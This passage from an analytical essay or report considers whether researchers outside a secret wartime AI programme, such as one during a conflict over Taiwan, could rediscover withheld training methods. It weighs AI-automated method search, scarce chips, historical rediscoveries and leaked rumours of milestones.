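Outsiders sometimes rediscovered wartime secrets, as Grote Reber did with the Sun's radio waves. If AI researchers could do the same, withheld methods would matter less. In the invented example, 6.5 advances stay secret after three quarters of the advances are released. If outsiders rediscovered half of the secret ones, their delay would fall from about 10 months to about 6, plus the time the rediscovery took.

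AI systems might do some of this work. Outsiders could run many copies of a good model, have each test possible training methods, and keep the ones that improved the results.

The search would take a lot of computing power, which could be scarce for years after a war over Taiwan. Outsiders with few chips could test methods only on small models, and a method that helps a small model does not always help a large one.

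Knowing roughly what a method is may not be enough to get its full benefit. Purdue's wartime reports described signs of the transistor effect, but nobody who read them explained it.

The insiders would also have better models and probably more chips, and could use them to make further discoveries while outsiders were still trying to repeat the old ones. Better AI researchers would help outsiders close a fixed gap, but would help less if the insiders were still widening it.

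Outsiders would also need to know what to look for. Some participants in the interview study expected insiders to leak milestones or companies to boast about them, and even a rumour that a certain result was possible could help outsiders choose which experiments to fund. Outsiders would probably hear fewer such rumours during a war, with criminal penalties for disclosure. A public list of the problems that secret research had solved, without the solutions, would reveal more than most officials would like, but it would save outsiders a lot of searching.
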